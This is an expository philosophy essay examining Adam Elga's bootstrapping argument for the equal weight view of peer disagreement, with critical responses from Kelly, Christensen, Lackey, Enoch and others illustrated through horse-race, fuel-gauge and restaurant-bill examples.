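# Elga's bootstrapping argument against steadfastness in peer disagreement

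## The argument and the ideas it uses

Philosophers who write about peer disagreement ask what you should believe when someone you consider an equally good judge reaches the opposite conclusion about the same matter. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) uses the example of a horse race. You and a friend watch Horse A and Horse B cross the finish line. Before the race, you thought the two of you were equally good at judging such races. Now you are confident that A won, and your friend is equally confident that B did. You have no photograph or official result to check. May you still think that you are probably the one who is right?

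Elga, a philosopher at Princeton University, argues that you should not favor your own view when you disagree about which horse won a race with a friend you consider an equally good judge. If you were entitled to favor it, you could also conclude that you are the better judge by comparing your judgments over enough races, without ever finding out which horses won. Elga calls that absurd, and infers that once you know of the disagreement you should think it 50% likely that you are right.

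### Peers, and three views about them

For Elga, you count someone as an epistemic peer about a claim when you think that, if the two of you come to disagree about it, you are equally likely to be mistaken. Gary Gutting, who introduced the term, meant an equal in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues, and Thomas Kelly added equal familiarity with the evidence and arguments. You might think a colleague is as clever, careful and well read as you are, but still expect her to be the one in error if you ever disagree about the date of a manuscript, because she relies on a handbook you think is poor. She could then be your peer in Gutting's sense but not in Elga's. Elga defends his unusual definition by saying that it would be odd to call someone a peer about a claim while expecting her to be more likely than you to get it wrong.

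The definition also concerns what you think of the other person, whether or not you are right about her. Evidence about advisors can mislead, so someone with good grounds for thinking a wise advisor is a fool is reasonable to act on those grounds.

According to the equal weight view, which Elga defends, when you learn that an advisor disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal your prior probability of being right in such a disagreement. If the advisor is a peer, that probability is 50%. Steadfast views, by contrast, allow you to stay more confident in your own verdict than in a peer's, at least sometimes. Elga singles out two. On the extra weight view, your verdict deserves more weight because it is yours, so learning that a peer disagrees should move you towards her verdict, but less than halfway. On the right-reasons view, which Elga takes from a 2005 paper by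 Kelly, whoever judged the shared evidence correctly may hold firm, and whoever misjudged it should switch. A strict version lets the correct party ignore the disagreement entirely, while a milder one requires some movement, but less than halfway.

Steadfast views are attractive because they avoid two apparent problems with the equal weight view. People you would naturally call your peers disagree with you about politics, philosophy and much of science, so the equal weight view seems to require you to suspend judgment on nearly every contested question. If you have 99 peers, it also seems to reduce your own careful thinking to one vote in a hundred. Elga raises both complaints before offering any argument for the view, and concedes that it is not obviously right, even if it is right. The bootstrapping argument therefore has to be strong enough to outweigh these complaints.

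### The argument

Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. If, on learning that a peer disagrees with you, you may be more than 50% confident that you are right, then you thereby get some evidence that you are the better judge.
2. The bare fact that you and a peer disagree gives you no evidence that you are the better judge.
3. So, on learning that a peer disagrees with you, you may not be more than 50% confident that you are right.

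The first premise relies on two claims. If you are 70% confident that you called this race correctly, you are 70% confident that your friend called it wrongly, and a race that only one of you gets right is slight evidence that that person is the better judge. The second premise appeals to intuition, which Elga strengthens by extending the example to a long series of races. You and your friend judge the races independently and then compare your lists, with no outside information about the results. If you should be 70% confident of being right in each dispute, you should end up extremely confident that you have the better record, and therefore that you are the better judge, even though you have only compared lists. Elga argues that without some earlier reason to rate yourself higher, the disputes are no evidence that your friend made most of the mistakes.

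A parallel argument rules out going below 50%, which leaves exactly 50%. If you gave your friend's verdicts more weight than your own, you could come to believe you were the worse judge merely by noting how often she disagreed with you, which is no more sensible.

Elga adds that the conclusion is absurd no matter who judged better. Even if you called the races far more accurately than your friend, comparing the lists gives you no evidence that you did. This matters for the right-reasons view, whose defenders could otherwise reply that they let people conclude they are the better judge only when they have in fact judged better. Elga grants that they are committed to no more than that, but holds that the conclusion is absurd even in that case.

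Elga first makes the argument about races, then repeats it almost word for word for claims that two people judge on the same evidence, such as whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s. A reader could accept the conclusion about races and still doubt this extension, because at the racetrack you have little to go on except how the finish looked to you, whereas you can re-examine crime statistics after discovering the disagreement.

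The core of the argument predates Elga's paper. It comes from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), which Elga cites and which was first read at Princeton in the fall of 2004. Christensen considers two weather forecasters with equal training, equal data and equally good records. One puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. If asked beforehand who would be more likely to have blundered if they reached those figures, each should have answered that both were equally likely. Each also knew that in such a case she would have some convincing-looking reasoning for her own figure, so having that reasoning now is no reason to think that the other forecaster blundered. Christensen compares the forecasters to two people whose watches, of the same make and age, show 4:10 and 4:20. The fact that one of the watches is on your wrist is no evidence about which is wrong. Christensen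 concludes that the mere fact of disagreement cannot show that you are the one with the advantage. This reasoning is about how best to explain a single dispute, while Elga's version shows what would follow if you explained dispute after dispute in your own favour.

### The argument in numbers

Elga's argument contains no arithmetic apart from the figure of 70%, but an example with invented numbers shows how the first premise works. Suppose you are unsure how you compare with your friend. Your chance of being right in a dispute with her might be 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and you give these possibilities credences (degrees of belief) of 25%, 50% and 25%. Your overall chance of being right is then 0.5, so she is your peer in Elga's sense.

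Now you disagree about a race. If an official result proved you right, your credence that your chance is 0.8 would rise from 25% to 40% by Bayes' theorem (0.25 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4), and if it proved you wrong, that credence would drop to 10%. But no official result arrives, and you only become 70% sure that you were right, so your new credence is the weighted average of the two, 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%.

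| Your chance of being right in a dispute | Credence before | After becoming 70% sure you were right | After staying at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 19% | 25% |

The chance you give yourself of being right in the next dispute has risen only modestly, from 50% to 53.6%, but by Elga's definition you no longer count your friend as a peer. All that has happened is that she said "B" where you said "A". If you had stayed at 50% on whether you were right in this dispute, the mixture would have been even and none of your credences would have changed.

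Suppose, in another invented case, that you and your friend have 100 disputes and you are 70% confident that you were right in each. You should expect to have been right in 70 and your friend in 30, whether or not the disputes are related, because expected values add. But how confident you should be that you have the better record depends on how your errors are related. If they are independent, so that learning you were wrong about one race would leave your confidence about the others unchanged, the probability that you were right more than 50 times is above 99.99%. Equally good judges with independent errors would split at least as unevenly as 70 to 30 in fewer than one in ten thousand such series, so a record like that would be strong evidence of a difference in ability.

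Suppose, though, that one of you has mixed up the jockeys' colours for the whole afternoon. Then you are right in all 100 disputes or wrong in all 100, and your confidence that you have the better record is 70%, just as it was for a single race. Elga has the two friends judge independently of each other, but that does not rule out such a mix-up. Extreme confidence therefore also requires the assumption that errors in different races are largely independent. This is reasonable for most long series, since the causes of mistakes vary from race to race, but the argument does not need this assumption. Even with the colours mixed up, comparing lists has raised your confidence that you have the better record from 50% to 70%.

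Some of Elga's critics object to an earlier step in the argument. Kelly denies that a steadfast thinker must be 70% confident in every dispute, and a proposal from Jonathan Weisberg would block the inference from the individual verdicts to a track record.

### The fuel gauge

Elga models the argument on a well-known objection to reliabilism, the view that a reliable method can give you knowledge even if you do not know that the method is reliable. On this view, if your colour vision is reliable, you can know that a wall is red by looking at it, even if you know nothing about your eyesight. But then you can also know that your vision worked properly on this occasion. You could therefore come to know that your vision is reliable by looking at enough walls, without checking it against anything but itself.

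Jonathan Vogel gave the objection its standard example in 2000. In the retelling in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, a driver called Roxanne has a highly reliable fuel gauge and believes whatever it shows, without knowing that it is reliable. She sees that it reads "F" and, according to reliabilism, can thereby know that the tank is full, because the gauge is reliable. From these two beliefs, that the gauge reads "F" and that the tank is full, she concludes that the gauge was right this time. She does the same with many other readings on other days, notes that the gauge has been right every time, and infers by induction that it is reliable. Every step uses a reliable process, so reliabilism seems to imply that she now knows the gauge is reliable, even though she has never checked the fuel level in any other way. Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping,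 and the name is still used for gaining confidence that a source is reliable by checking it only against its own outputs.

Michael Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, offers an explanation of Roxanne's mistake that also applies well to the racetrack. Roxanne can tell before she starts that, whatever the gauge shows, she will conclude that it matches the tank. Her investigation might count in favour of the gauge but could never count against it. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation and holds that no correct theory of justification permits one, on the old principle that an inquiry which cannot undermine a conclusion cannot support it either. Someone who follows the extra weight view is in much the same position. In the numerical illustration, you resolve each dispute 70 to 30 in your own favour whichever horse you picked, so you could have predicted before the first race that your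 credence that you are the better judge would rise, and no dispute could have lowered it.

The right-reasons view resembles reliabilism even more closely. A reliabilist lets Roxanne trust the gauge only if it is in fact reliable, and a right-reasons theorist lets you trust your verdict over your friend's only if you in fact judged correctly. In each case, the permission depends on something the person has not independently checked.

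The comparison has limits. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that what he called the problem of easy knowledge affects not just reliabilism but any theory on which a source can give you knowledge before you know that it is reliable. The obvious solution is to require knowledge of reliability first, but that knowledge would have to come from a source whose reliability you also knew, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, James Van Cleve argues that theories with this requirement seem to lead to widespread scepticism. It would therefore be rash to rely on a blanket ban on trusting unvetted sources. Elga's second premise is much narrower. It denies only that comparing the verdicts of two judges you already rate as equals can tell you which of them is better, so you can accept it without solving the general problem of easy knowledge.

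### The refined view

As stated so far, the equal weight view ignores anything you learn while the dispute is going on. Elga's example is the weather. Suppose the day turns extremely hot, and you know that your friend, unlike you, cannot think straight in the heat. If you thought beforehand that in a hot-weather disagreement she would be the mistaken one with probability 80%, then when such a disagreement comes, you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken. Elga accordingly restates the view: your confidence in your own verdict should match the prior probability you gave to being right in a disagreement that arose in the circumstances you have since learned about. Writing C for those circumstances, the rule is:

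new P(I am right) = prior P(I am right | we disagree, and C)

This covers advisors you rate above or below yourself as well as peers, and it does not undermine the bootstrapping argument. After a series of disputes on hot afternoons, you may be confident that you have the better record. But you expected that before the first dispute, and you have learned nothing new from the disputes about who judges better in the heat.

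Your "prior" opinion of this friend, in Elga's sense, is your present opinion of her, setting aside your reasoning about the disputed issue and what you know of hers. It need not be an earlier opinion, since you may have made up your mind about the issue years before you met her, when you had no opinion of her. People can often set information aside in this way. For example, someone who knows Jennifer Lopez both in person and from the tabloids can say what she would think of Lopez if she ignored the tabloids.

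The circumstances can include how the answers strike you, which lets Elga handle a difficult case from Christensen. You and a friend split the bill for a modest dinner. You calculate that each share is $28, and she calculates $280. Surely you may think that she made a mistake. The refined view allows this, provided that before doing the sum you would have thought yourself more likely to be right in any disagreement where her answer seemed insane to you. Now suppose that your answer seems just as insane to her, and that in past disputes of this kind each of you has had to concede about half the time. The conditional probability that you are right is then 50% again, so you are entitled to only 50% confidence in your answer.

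For a disagreement over a multiplication problem, Elga allows C to include how much scratch paper each of you had, how much coffee you had drunk, how confident each of you felt, and even whether the problem involves carrying many 1s, if your friend is known to forget them. C must exclude the detailed chain of reasoning that led to your answer. To judge how likely you would be to be right given that exact chain, you would have to work through its steps, and your opinion would then no longer be prior to your thinking about the problem. If C included everything you had learned, the rule would also tell you only to update on all your new information, which a defender of a steadfast view can accept too. Someone who multiplied correctly could put each correct step into C, and a flawless assessment of C would give a probability close to 100% that the answer was right, however many peers had reached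 a different one. Excluding the steps prevents this because the disputed reasoning can't then be used to support its own correctness.

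## Kelly's reply: the evidence itself can show who judged better

Kelly no longer holds the strict right-reasons view. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), he defends the total evidence view, on which the right response to a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and the evidence that your peers' opinions provide.

The two views differ when you are right and everyone disagrees with you. Suppose you find a sound proof of a long-standing conjecture. You show it to one colleague after another, and each of them, working alone, judges it unsound. On the strict right-reasons view, you could ignore them all, because you judged the proof correctly. Kelly thinks you should lose some confidence, since you cannot be certain that your colleagues are the ones who made the mistake. Their verdicts are evidence that the proof is unsound, even though that evidence is misleading.

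Kelly objects that the equal weight view gives the original evidence no weight once you learn of the disagreement. Suppose the evidence you share with a peer makes some hypothesis unlikely. You see this and give the hypothesis a credence of 0.2, while your peer misreads the evidence and gives it 0.8. Kelly takes the equal weight view to require that you both move to 0.5, whatever the evidence supports. On the total evidence view, your two opinions count about equally in opposite directions, but the original evidence still counts against the hypothesis, so you should both end up somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5.

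The opinions count for more in some cases than in others. A single dissenter may matter little against a proof, but if a very large number of independent peers are evenly divided, you should suspend judgment even if you read the evidence correctly. At the racetrack, the total evidence view gives the same result as Elga's, because your only evidence is how the finish looked to each of you, and together these impressions favour neither horse. Kelly also has a simple account of absurd answers when splitting a restaurant bill. If your friend calculates that each share is $450 and you know that the whole bill was less than that, your knowledge of the bill almost completely outweighs her opinion.

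### The 70% supposition

Kelly agrees that the bootstrapping argument defeats the extra weight view. If everyone may favour their own verdicts, you and your friend can each conclude from the same disputes that you judge better than the other. Even the worse judge may draw this conclusion from disputes that arose only because she judged badly.

But Elga derives the absurd result by supposing that you should be, say, 70% confident of being right whenever the two of you disagree. Defenders of the total evidence view reject that supposition. They think you should favour your own answer in some disputes and your friend's in others, depending on what the evidence supports, and that no single level of confidence is right for all of them.

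This reply also lets Kelly accept both Elga's premise that the bare fact of disagreement is no evidence that you are the better judge and his premise that you get such evidence whenever you may be more than 50% confident that you are right. Both can be true if the evidence comes from, say, the crime statistics and not from the bare fact that your friend disagrees. Elga's conclusion follows only if you have nothing to go on except the two lists of verdicts, as at the racetrack.

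Kelly accepts that a series of disputes can lead you to demote a peer. In Case 8, you begin by counting your friend as a peer, and then the two of you disagree many times. In the vast majority of these disputes, the evidence supports your position better, and you think so because you appreciate the evidence more accurately than your friend does. Over time you conclude that you are the better judge. Elga would call this absurd, but Kelly disagrees.

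Case 9 is more familiar. At the first meeting of a seminar, another member strikes you as sensible, and you come to regard him as a peer. In later meetings you often disagree. His arguments seem flimsy to you and his answers to objections weak, though he would dispute this, and by the end of the semester you no longer count him as a peer. According to Kelly, whether this demotion is reasonable depends on whether the other member's answers really are weak or you are too dogmatic to see their merits, and you may find it very hard to tell which. Kelly concludes that Elga's argument proves too much if it rules out every demotion of this kind, because some of them are clearly reasonable.

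Case 9 is less damaging for Elga than Case 8. Your first impression rested on one meeting, so it was always open to revision, and you can often tell later that someone has changed the subject or contradicted himself without taking a side on the question yourself. Elga's refined view lets you count such observations among the circumstances of the disagreement. But in Case 8 you have nothing against your friend except your own reading of the disputed evidence, so Kelly's reply has to succeed there.

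### Upward epistemic push

Kelly argues that peers who have explained their reasons to each other are like people whose thermometers disagree but who can open them to see how each produced its reading. If the comparison holds, the peers are better placed than Roxanne, who cannot look inside her fuel gauge. One objection is that looking inside helps only if you can tell a sound mechanism from a faulty one, and the disagreement gives you reason to doubt that you can.

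Kelly replies by appealing to what he calls upward epistemic push. When your evidence really is good evidence for a claim, that fact helps justify you in believing that it is good evidence, provided you are competent to assess it. Both sides accept that there is also a downward push, so that if you get reason to doubt that your evidence supports a claim, you should become less confident of the claim.

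The argument starts with a single person. If you believe something because you recognise that your evidence supports it, then you are justified in thinking that your evidence supports it, since otherwise you would not have recognised this. You do not always need further evidence to recognise it. For example, you can recognise that your total evidence supports the belief that the sun is larger than the moon, and you cannot be relying on additional evidence, because you have none.

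Someone who misreads the evidence has not recognised what it supports, however sure she feels. Kelly infers that a peer who reads the evidence well is typically better justified in thinking she has done so than a peer who misreads it. To hold that the two are equally justified, a defender of equal weight would have to say that correctly recognising what the evidence supports gives you no more justification than mistakenly thinking you have recognised it, which Kelly finds dubious.

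In an invented example, Ruth and Simon begin as peers and then disagree about 100 questions, despite having the same evidence. Ruth reads the evidence well in 80 cases and badly in 20, and Simon does the reverse. Both feel equally sure of all their answers.

Elga thinks neither Ruth nor Simon can learn who has done better by comparing their verdicts. If Ruth says that her answers fit the evidence, Simon can sincerely say the same of his. Kelly thinks one of them is better justified, even though their situations feel the same from the inside. He concedes that Ruth could not persuade Simon by pointing to the disputed cases, but denies that good evidence must be able to persuade every reasonable person.

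Suppose that in each dispute, after allowing for the disagreement, the total evidence makes the better-supported answer 70% likely to be true. Ruth should expect to have been right 62 times (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), and Simon should expect 38. On Kelly's view, then, Simon should conclude that he is the worse judge. If each is instead 70% sure of every answer they gave, each will expect to have been right 70 times. Ruth's estimate is too high by 8 and Simon's by 32, but neither can discover this from how sure they feel.

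Kelly's account may therefore explain which of them is justified, but it does not give either of them a way to find out. He thinks no plausible theory of justification guarantees that careful reflection will reveal your mistakes. That seems right, but it does not fully answer Elga's worry. Even if Ruth is justified in trusting her reading of each case, she still seems to need some other check before she concludes from those same readings that she is the better reader.

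### Independence

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), David Christensen tries to state the rule that Ruth would be breaking. Under this rule, which he calls Independence, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your initial opinion about a claim when you assess someone else's opinion about it to decide how far to revise your own. The rule is meant to stop you from arguing that the claim is true, that the other person denies it, and that she must therefore be wrong this time. If that argument were allowed, a non-expert could use it to dismiss any number of experts.

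If Independence is correct, you may not favour your own side in the disputes of Case 8, so you never build up a record of apparent victories. But a defender of Elga who relies on Independence here has changed the argument. Elga offered the absurdity of bootstrapping as a reason to reject steadfast views. If Case 8 looks absurd only to someone who already thinks you must set your own reasoning aside, the bootstrapping argument gives Kelly no new reason to accept equal weight.

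Independence is also hard to state precisely. Christensen offers his wording only as an approximation, for the simple case in which two people have different credences in one claim. He adds that a full account must address difficult issues about how to respond to evidence of your own errors, and that reasonable accounts without Independence face them too. It is unclear how much you should set aside. Read literally, the principle excludes only your reasoning about the disputed claim, so you could still rate someone lower for her views on neighbouring questions. The principle also doesn't settle what to do if this leaves you almost nothing to judge her by. It could require you to give way unless you have independent reason to rate yourself higher, or it could let you hold firm unless you have independent reason to rate her as your equal.

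In other cases Independence seems to exclude too much. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin 2025) adapts an example of Kelly's in which Max, an editor, tells his colleague Rory that the Black Death never happened. Rory had counted Max as a peer on common historical knowledge. It seems reasonable for her to reply that it did happen and that Max is wrong, but Independence appears to forbid this. Christensen's strategy is to have her reason instead that sane, informed people do not make honest mistakes of this kind, so Max is probably joking or not himself.

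Justin prefers to narrow the principle, so that you set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. Rory and Max are peers on common historical knowledge, so Rory cannot appeal to that, but she can appeal to a magazine article about the plague that she recently read. Justin admits that the boundary of common knowledge is unclear, and that the narrower principle may still give the wrong answer if Max has read the same article. It is also odd that Rory needs the article at all.

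Another of Justin's examples makes a stronger case for some such principle. A pilot correctly calculates that she has enough fuel. Her co-pilot then warns that they risk hypoxia at this altitude, a lack of oxygen that leaves people feeling clear-headed while they get such calculations wrong half the time. She would be reckless to dismiss the warning just because she is sure of her sums. Kelly can agree that she should become less confident, but the upward push suggests that she may stay more confident than a pilot who felt just as clear-headed and got the sums wrong.

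Justin's defence of equal weight helps to show which principles its supporters need, but it does not answer Kelly's reply to Elga. Justin retells the bootstrapping argument with two copy-editors and assumes that each is 70% confident in every dispute, which is the assumption Kelly rejects.

### Ann and Beth

The question of how much to set aside matters most for moral and political disputes. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They also disagree about whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these linked questions. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she expects Beth to be the one who is mistaken if they disagree about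 it. Beth thinks the same of Ann. Neither counts the other as a peer, so the equal weight view does not require them to suspend judgment.

Kelly suspects that this conflicts with the ban on bootstrapping, because Ann is using her own disputed beliefs to deny that Beth is her peer. He imagines two ways you might get to know a friend like Beth, with whom you also agree about many other moral questions. In the first, you discover the disagreements first, decide that she is not your peer, and later explain the agreements by saying that she gets some things right anyway. In the second, you discover the agreements first and come to regard her as a peer. When the disagreements emerge, the ban prevents you from demoting her, so you have to suspend judgment on all the disputed questions. You have the same information either way, so it seems wrong that the order in which you learned it should matter.

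Elga can answer the objection as Kelly states it, because a "prior" opinion in Elga's sense need not be one you held earlier. Whichever way you got to know the other person, you now have the same information and set the same things aside, so you should reach the same verdict.

This answer leaves a harder problem. If you set aside only your reasoning about abortion, you can still trust Beth's judgment less because she disagrees with you on the linked questions, even if you once regarded her as a peer. You could also count her view of abortion against her when you turn to the question of souls. If the same method were allowed at the racetrack, you could discount your friend's verdict on the hundredth race because you think she got the 99 earlier ones wrong, which would again be bootstrapping.

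Suppose instead that Ann sets aside the whole cluster of linked questions. Elga thinks this would exclude so much of her moral and political thinking that there would be no definite fact about what opinion of Beth remained. That blocks the bootstrapping, but it also means that the equal weight view gives Ann no guidance. Elga can therefore avoid Kelly's objection about order, but he still needs a principled reason for setting aside all the races at the track and only one question in Ann's case.

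### Kelly's counter-charge

Kelly also objects that the equal weight view allows a kind of bootstrapping, a point he owes to Aaron Bronfman. In his example, two peers share evidence that makes 0.3 the only rational credence in some hypothesis. Both misread it badly, and one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They follow the equal weight view and settle on 0.8. According to Kelly, a defender of the view must call 0.8 reasonable, although neither peer had good reason to be confident before they met, and they have since learned only each other's mistaken credences.

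This fault differs from the one Elga describes because Kelly's two peers draw no conclusion about who is reliable. An irrational belief about another matter becomes rational too easily, which is why Brian Weatherson calls the phenomenon "epistemic laundering". The objection gives you a reason to doubt the equal weight view, but it does not show where Elga's argument for it goes wrong.

Kelly thinks that if many generally reliable people independently made the same mistake, they could reasonably believe the conclusion once they learned that they agreed. His objection is only that two people are too few. Conciliationists cannot avoid this objection by no longer averaging credences. Christensen points out that if you are 92% confident and learn that a peer is 91% confident, you should become more confident, because she has confirmed that you probably made no mistake. By that reasoning, the two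 peers who misread the evidence might end up even more confident than 80%.

Christensen's main reply is that conciliation is the right response to one piece of evidence, the peer's opinion. Someone who misread the original evidence can respond correctly to the peer's opinion and still have an irrational belief overall. This blocks the laundering, but Tal objects in *Disagreement and Easy Bootstrapping* (2021) that it doesn't answer the original question of what to believe after a disagreement. Also, someone who notices her mistake and adopts her peer's correct credence seems fully rational without having compromised. If we add that people who start out irrational should correct their mistakes instead of compromising, only those who were rational to begin with have a duty to compromise.

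Weatherson suggests openly accepting that restriction. Tal compares the restricted rule to one that requires helmets only for cyclists who are not going to crash. Compromising with peers was meant to protect us from our own errors, but the restricted rule applies only to people who have not made one.

Another option is to start from the credence that the original evidence supports, whatever you actually believed, and adjust it for the disagreement. Under this rule, two people who misread the evidence can no longer make their belief rational just by meeting in the middle. Tal replies that you could not follow the rule and also rationally believe that you had followed it correctly. If you knew you had identified what the original evidence supports, you would have no reason to adjust your credence. If you doubt it, you hold a belief that you seriously doubt is rational, and conciliation was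 supposed to remove that kind of tension.

Tal directs this objection at conciliatory views, but it seems to apply to Kelly's as well. In the example of 0.2 and 0.8, you read the evidence correctly and should still move part of the way towards your peer. If upward push justifies you in believing that you read it correctly, Kelly has to explain why you should move at all. Kelly would answer that you are justified but not certain, so you should still give your peer's opinion some weight. But a stronger push leaves less doubt, and Kelly gives no general rule for weighing the push against your peer's opinion.

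## Other ways to favour one's own judgment: Lackey, Enoch and Weisberg

Kelly lets you favour your own verdict when the shared evidence supports it, but other philosophers resist Elga's argument at different points. Jennifer Lackey's view implies that two people who rate each other as equals are seldom in equal positions once they disagree, because each knows more about their own state than about the other's. David Enoch thinks a disagreement can itself be evidence that the other person is the worse judge. Jonathan Weisberg's account of bootstrapping might let you favour your own judgment in each dispute but stop you from using the combined results to conclude that you are the better judge.

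### Personal information

In *A justificationist view of disagreement’s epistemic significance*, Lackey (2008) argues that whether you can reasonably keep your belief when a peer disagrees depends on how confident you justifiably were and what you know about your own situation. She rejects both the general view that you can and the general view that you can't. On her justificationist view, you may hold firm if your justified confidence was very high and you have personal information, such as knowing that you are sober, rested and sincere when you don't know as much about the other person. If your confidence was low, you should revise your belief.

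Besong quotes one of Lackey's examples in *Disagreeing with Confidence*. You have lived in Chicago for fifteen years and often eat at My Thai on Michigan Avenue. Your neighbour Jack moved in the same weekend as you, knows the city equally well, and sometimes runs into you at the restaurant. He tells you that My Thai is on State Street. Lackey thinks you may go on believing that it is on Michigan Avenue, because someone who has eaten there so often would hardly get the street wrong unless something was the matter with him, and you can rule out more of the possible problems in yourself than in Jack.

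In another example, you are in a library with your friend Eva when you glimpse a bird through the window and hastily decide it was a magpie. Eva, who was looking out the same window, says that nothing flew by. According to Lackey, you may remain confident that something flew by, but you were never entitled to much confidence that it was a magpie, or even a bird.

An invented example shows why confidence and personal information work together. Suppose that you and Jack each get an easy yes-or-no question wrong only when something unusual is the matter, such as drunkenness, which happens 1% of the time. You check your own condition and reduce your risk of error to 0.1%. If your errors are independent and you now disagree, the probability that Jack is wrong is about 91%. Now suppose the question is hard, and each of you would often get it wrong even in perfect health. Jack's risk is 11%, and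 yours, after the same check, is 10.1%. If you disagree, the probability that Jack is wrong is only about 52%. Knowing that you are sober helps a great deal if such unusual conditions are the only probable causes of error, but very little if ordinary mistakes are common.

This suggests how Lackey could answer the bootstrapping argument. After many disputes about familiar restaurants, you may well think that Jack made most of the mistakes. But you could have worked out the 91% before the first dispute, so you have what Elga calls an "antecedent reason" to favour yourself. Elga's refined view lets you take account of how confident each of you is and what each of you has drunk. Jack can be your peer about Chicago in general without being your peer in a dispute where you are both certain and you can vouch only for yourself.

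You could even learn from a long series of such disputes that you are the better judge. If Jack kept contradicting you about places you both know, you would suspect that one of you had a lasting memory problem, and you already thought Jack more likely to have one. Elga can accept this, because your conclusion depends on what you knew beforehand as well as on the disputes. Jack may reason the same way about you, since he knows things about himself that you don't. If each of you knew as much about the other's condition as about your own, neither of you would have this advantage.

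Elga and Lackey therefore agree when personal information justifies favouring your own judgment. They may disagree when you and Jack feel equally certain and have the same amount of personal information, but only you have good grounds for your certainty. Lackey requires confidence to be justified, whereas Elga does not let you re-examine the disputed reasoning to check whether yours is. If you may favour your own judgment because your grounds are better, Lackey's answer becomes much like Kelly's.

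### The restaurant bill

Elga and Lackey can also agree about the restaurant bill, where Elga lets you favour your $28 over your friend's $280. On Lackey's view, you are highly confident with good reason, and you know you aren't joking but can't be as sure that your friend isn't.

Their explanations are harder to defend in the symmetrical version, where each of you finds the other's answer insane and your past record in such disputes is even. Elga allows you only 50% confidence in this case, which Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, finds deeply implausible. He uses the version in which your friend's figure for one share exceeds the whole bill, and argues that no history of past disagreements should make you take such an obviously false answer seriously.

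Bogardus adds a case about pain. A neuroscientist has connected your brain to Jones's so that you both have the same sensations, and you have equally good records of describing them. You now feel as much pain as if you had stepped in a bear trap, but Jones reports no pain. Even if you have been wrong in half of your past disputes of this kind, you should not doubt that you are in pain.

According to Bogardus, you sometimes "just see" that something is true, without relying on a report from your senses or memory. If Jones denies something you just see, then he lacks your evidence, he doesn't really disagree, or something has gone wrong with him. By contrast, when you calculate a share of $43 and your friend calculates $45, you are both relying on memory and several steps of arithmetic. Your calculations are like two equally reliable instruments with different readings, so you should give them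 equal weight.

This is convincing about pain, because it is hard to see how you could be mistaken about being in pain, but it is less convincing about the bill. If you really had been wrong in half of the disputes where you and your friend each found the other's answer insane, your sense of just seeing the truth would be a poor guide there. Perhaps Elga's verdict sounds wrong only because nobody we know has such a record. In any case, you judge a close finish between two horses by a fallible impression, so Bogardus's distinction does not help you to favour your own judgment at the racetrack.

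### Besong's charge of dogmatism

Besong objects that Lackey's view makes some beliefs too secure. He takes her to hold that disagreement never rationally requires you to give up a belief if you are justifiably very confident in it and you know more about your own condition than about the other person's. You nearly always know more about your own condition, so disagreement could almost never threaten such a belief.

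In Besong's main example, Keith sees a man hide a library book under his coat and recognises him as his student Tom Grabit. Keith calls out "Tom", and the man runs away. Keith's colleague Terence, who also teaches Tom, says it can't have been Tom. Tom had told Terence that he would be thousands of miles away at a conference, and Terence has heard that Tom has an identical twin. Keith should surely become less confident. But he had good reason to be very confident, and he knows more about his own condition than about Terence's, so on Besong's reading he may stay as confident as before.

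In Besong's continuation of the bird story, Eva explains that engineering students have been testing holograms around campus that are visible only from certain angles, including one of a bird. If you were already entitled to conclude that something was wrong with Eva, you could dismiss her explanation too.

Lackey might mean to cover only the effect of the disagreement itself, not new evidence that emerges during it. Besong replies that Lackey is interested in ordinary disagreements, in which people often have different background evidence. He adds that Keith can't neatly separate the evidence from the person, because how seriously he should take the story about the twin depends partly on how much he trusts Terence.

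The invented figures suggest a simpler repair, which is to count personal information only against the explanations of a mistake that it helps to rule out. Keith's knowledge that he is sober does not help him tell identical twins apart, so he should become less confident once he has reason to think that Tom has a twin. Besong allows that Lackey may hold a weaker view of this sort, close to Michael Bergmann's, on which you may hold firm only if the most rational response is to think the other person is mistaken. He complains that its defenders don't explain when that response is the most rational. Elga could answer that it depends on how likely you would have thought the other person was to be wrong in those circumstances, but he would not let you use the disputed belief to work this out.

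### Enoch and the first-person perspective

Enoch starts from the fact that you can judge other people's reliability only by using your own faculties. In *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*, Lee illustrates Enoch's argument with two friends who regard each other as peers about chocolate. Suppose you are one of them and Solomon is the other. You taste a mousse and conclude that it contains Guanaja, a chocolate with 70% cocoa, but Solomon thinks it is Caraïbe, which has 66%. To decide how far to trust Solomon, you have to rely heavily on his past record, which consists of the times he seemed to you to be right or wrong. Now he seems to you to be wrong, so Enoch thinks you should trust him less than before, unless you have some special reason to doubt yourself, such as being drunk.

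Enoch says that you are demoting Solomon because he believes that the mousse isn't Guanaja when it is, and not merely because your beliefs differ, which would count equally against you both. But the same reasoning applies at the racetrack, where your friend believes that B won when, as you see it, A did. You could then go down the two lists of verdicts and mark her down for every race on which you disagree. Enoch describes the evidence differently from Elga, but he seems to accept the conclusion that Elga calls absurd. He admits that this begs the question against the other person, but thinks that we must sometimes do so to avoid radical scepticism.

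On Lee's reading, Enoch's method is also lopsided. When Solomon seems right, you get evidence that he is as reliable as you are, but not more reliable. When he seems wrong, you get evidence that he is less reliable. So his rating can fall below yours, but it cannot rise above yours unless you have a special reason to doubt yourself. This is close to the kind of investigation that Titelbaum rejects because it cannot count against you.

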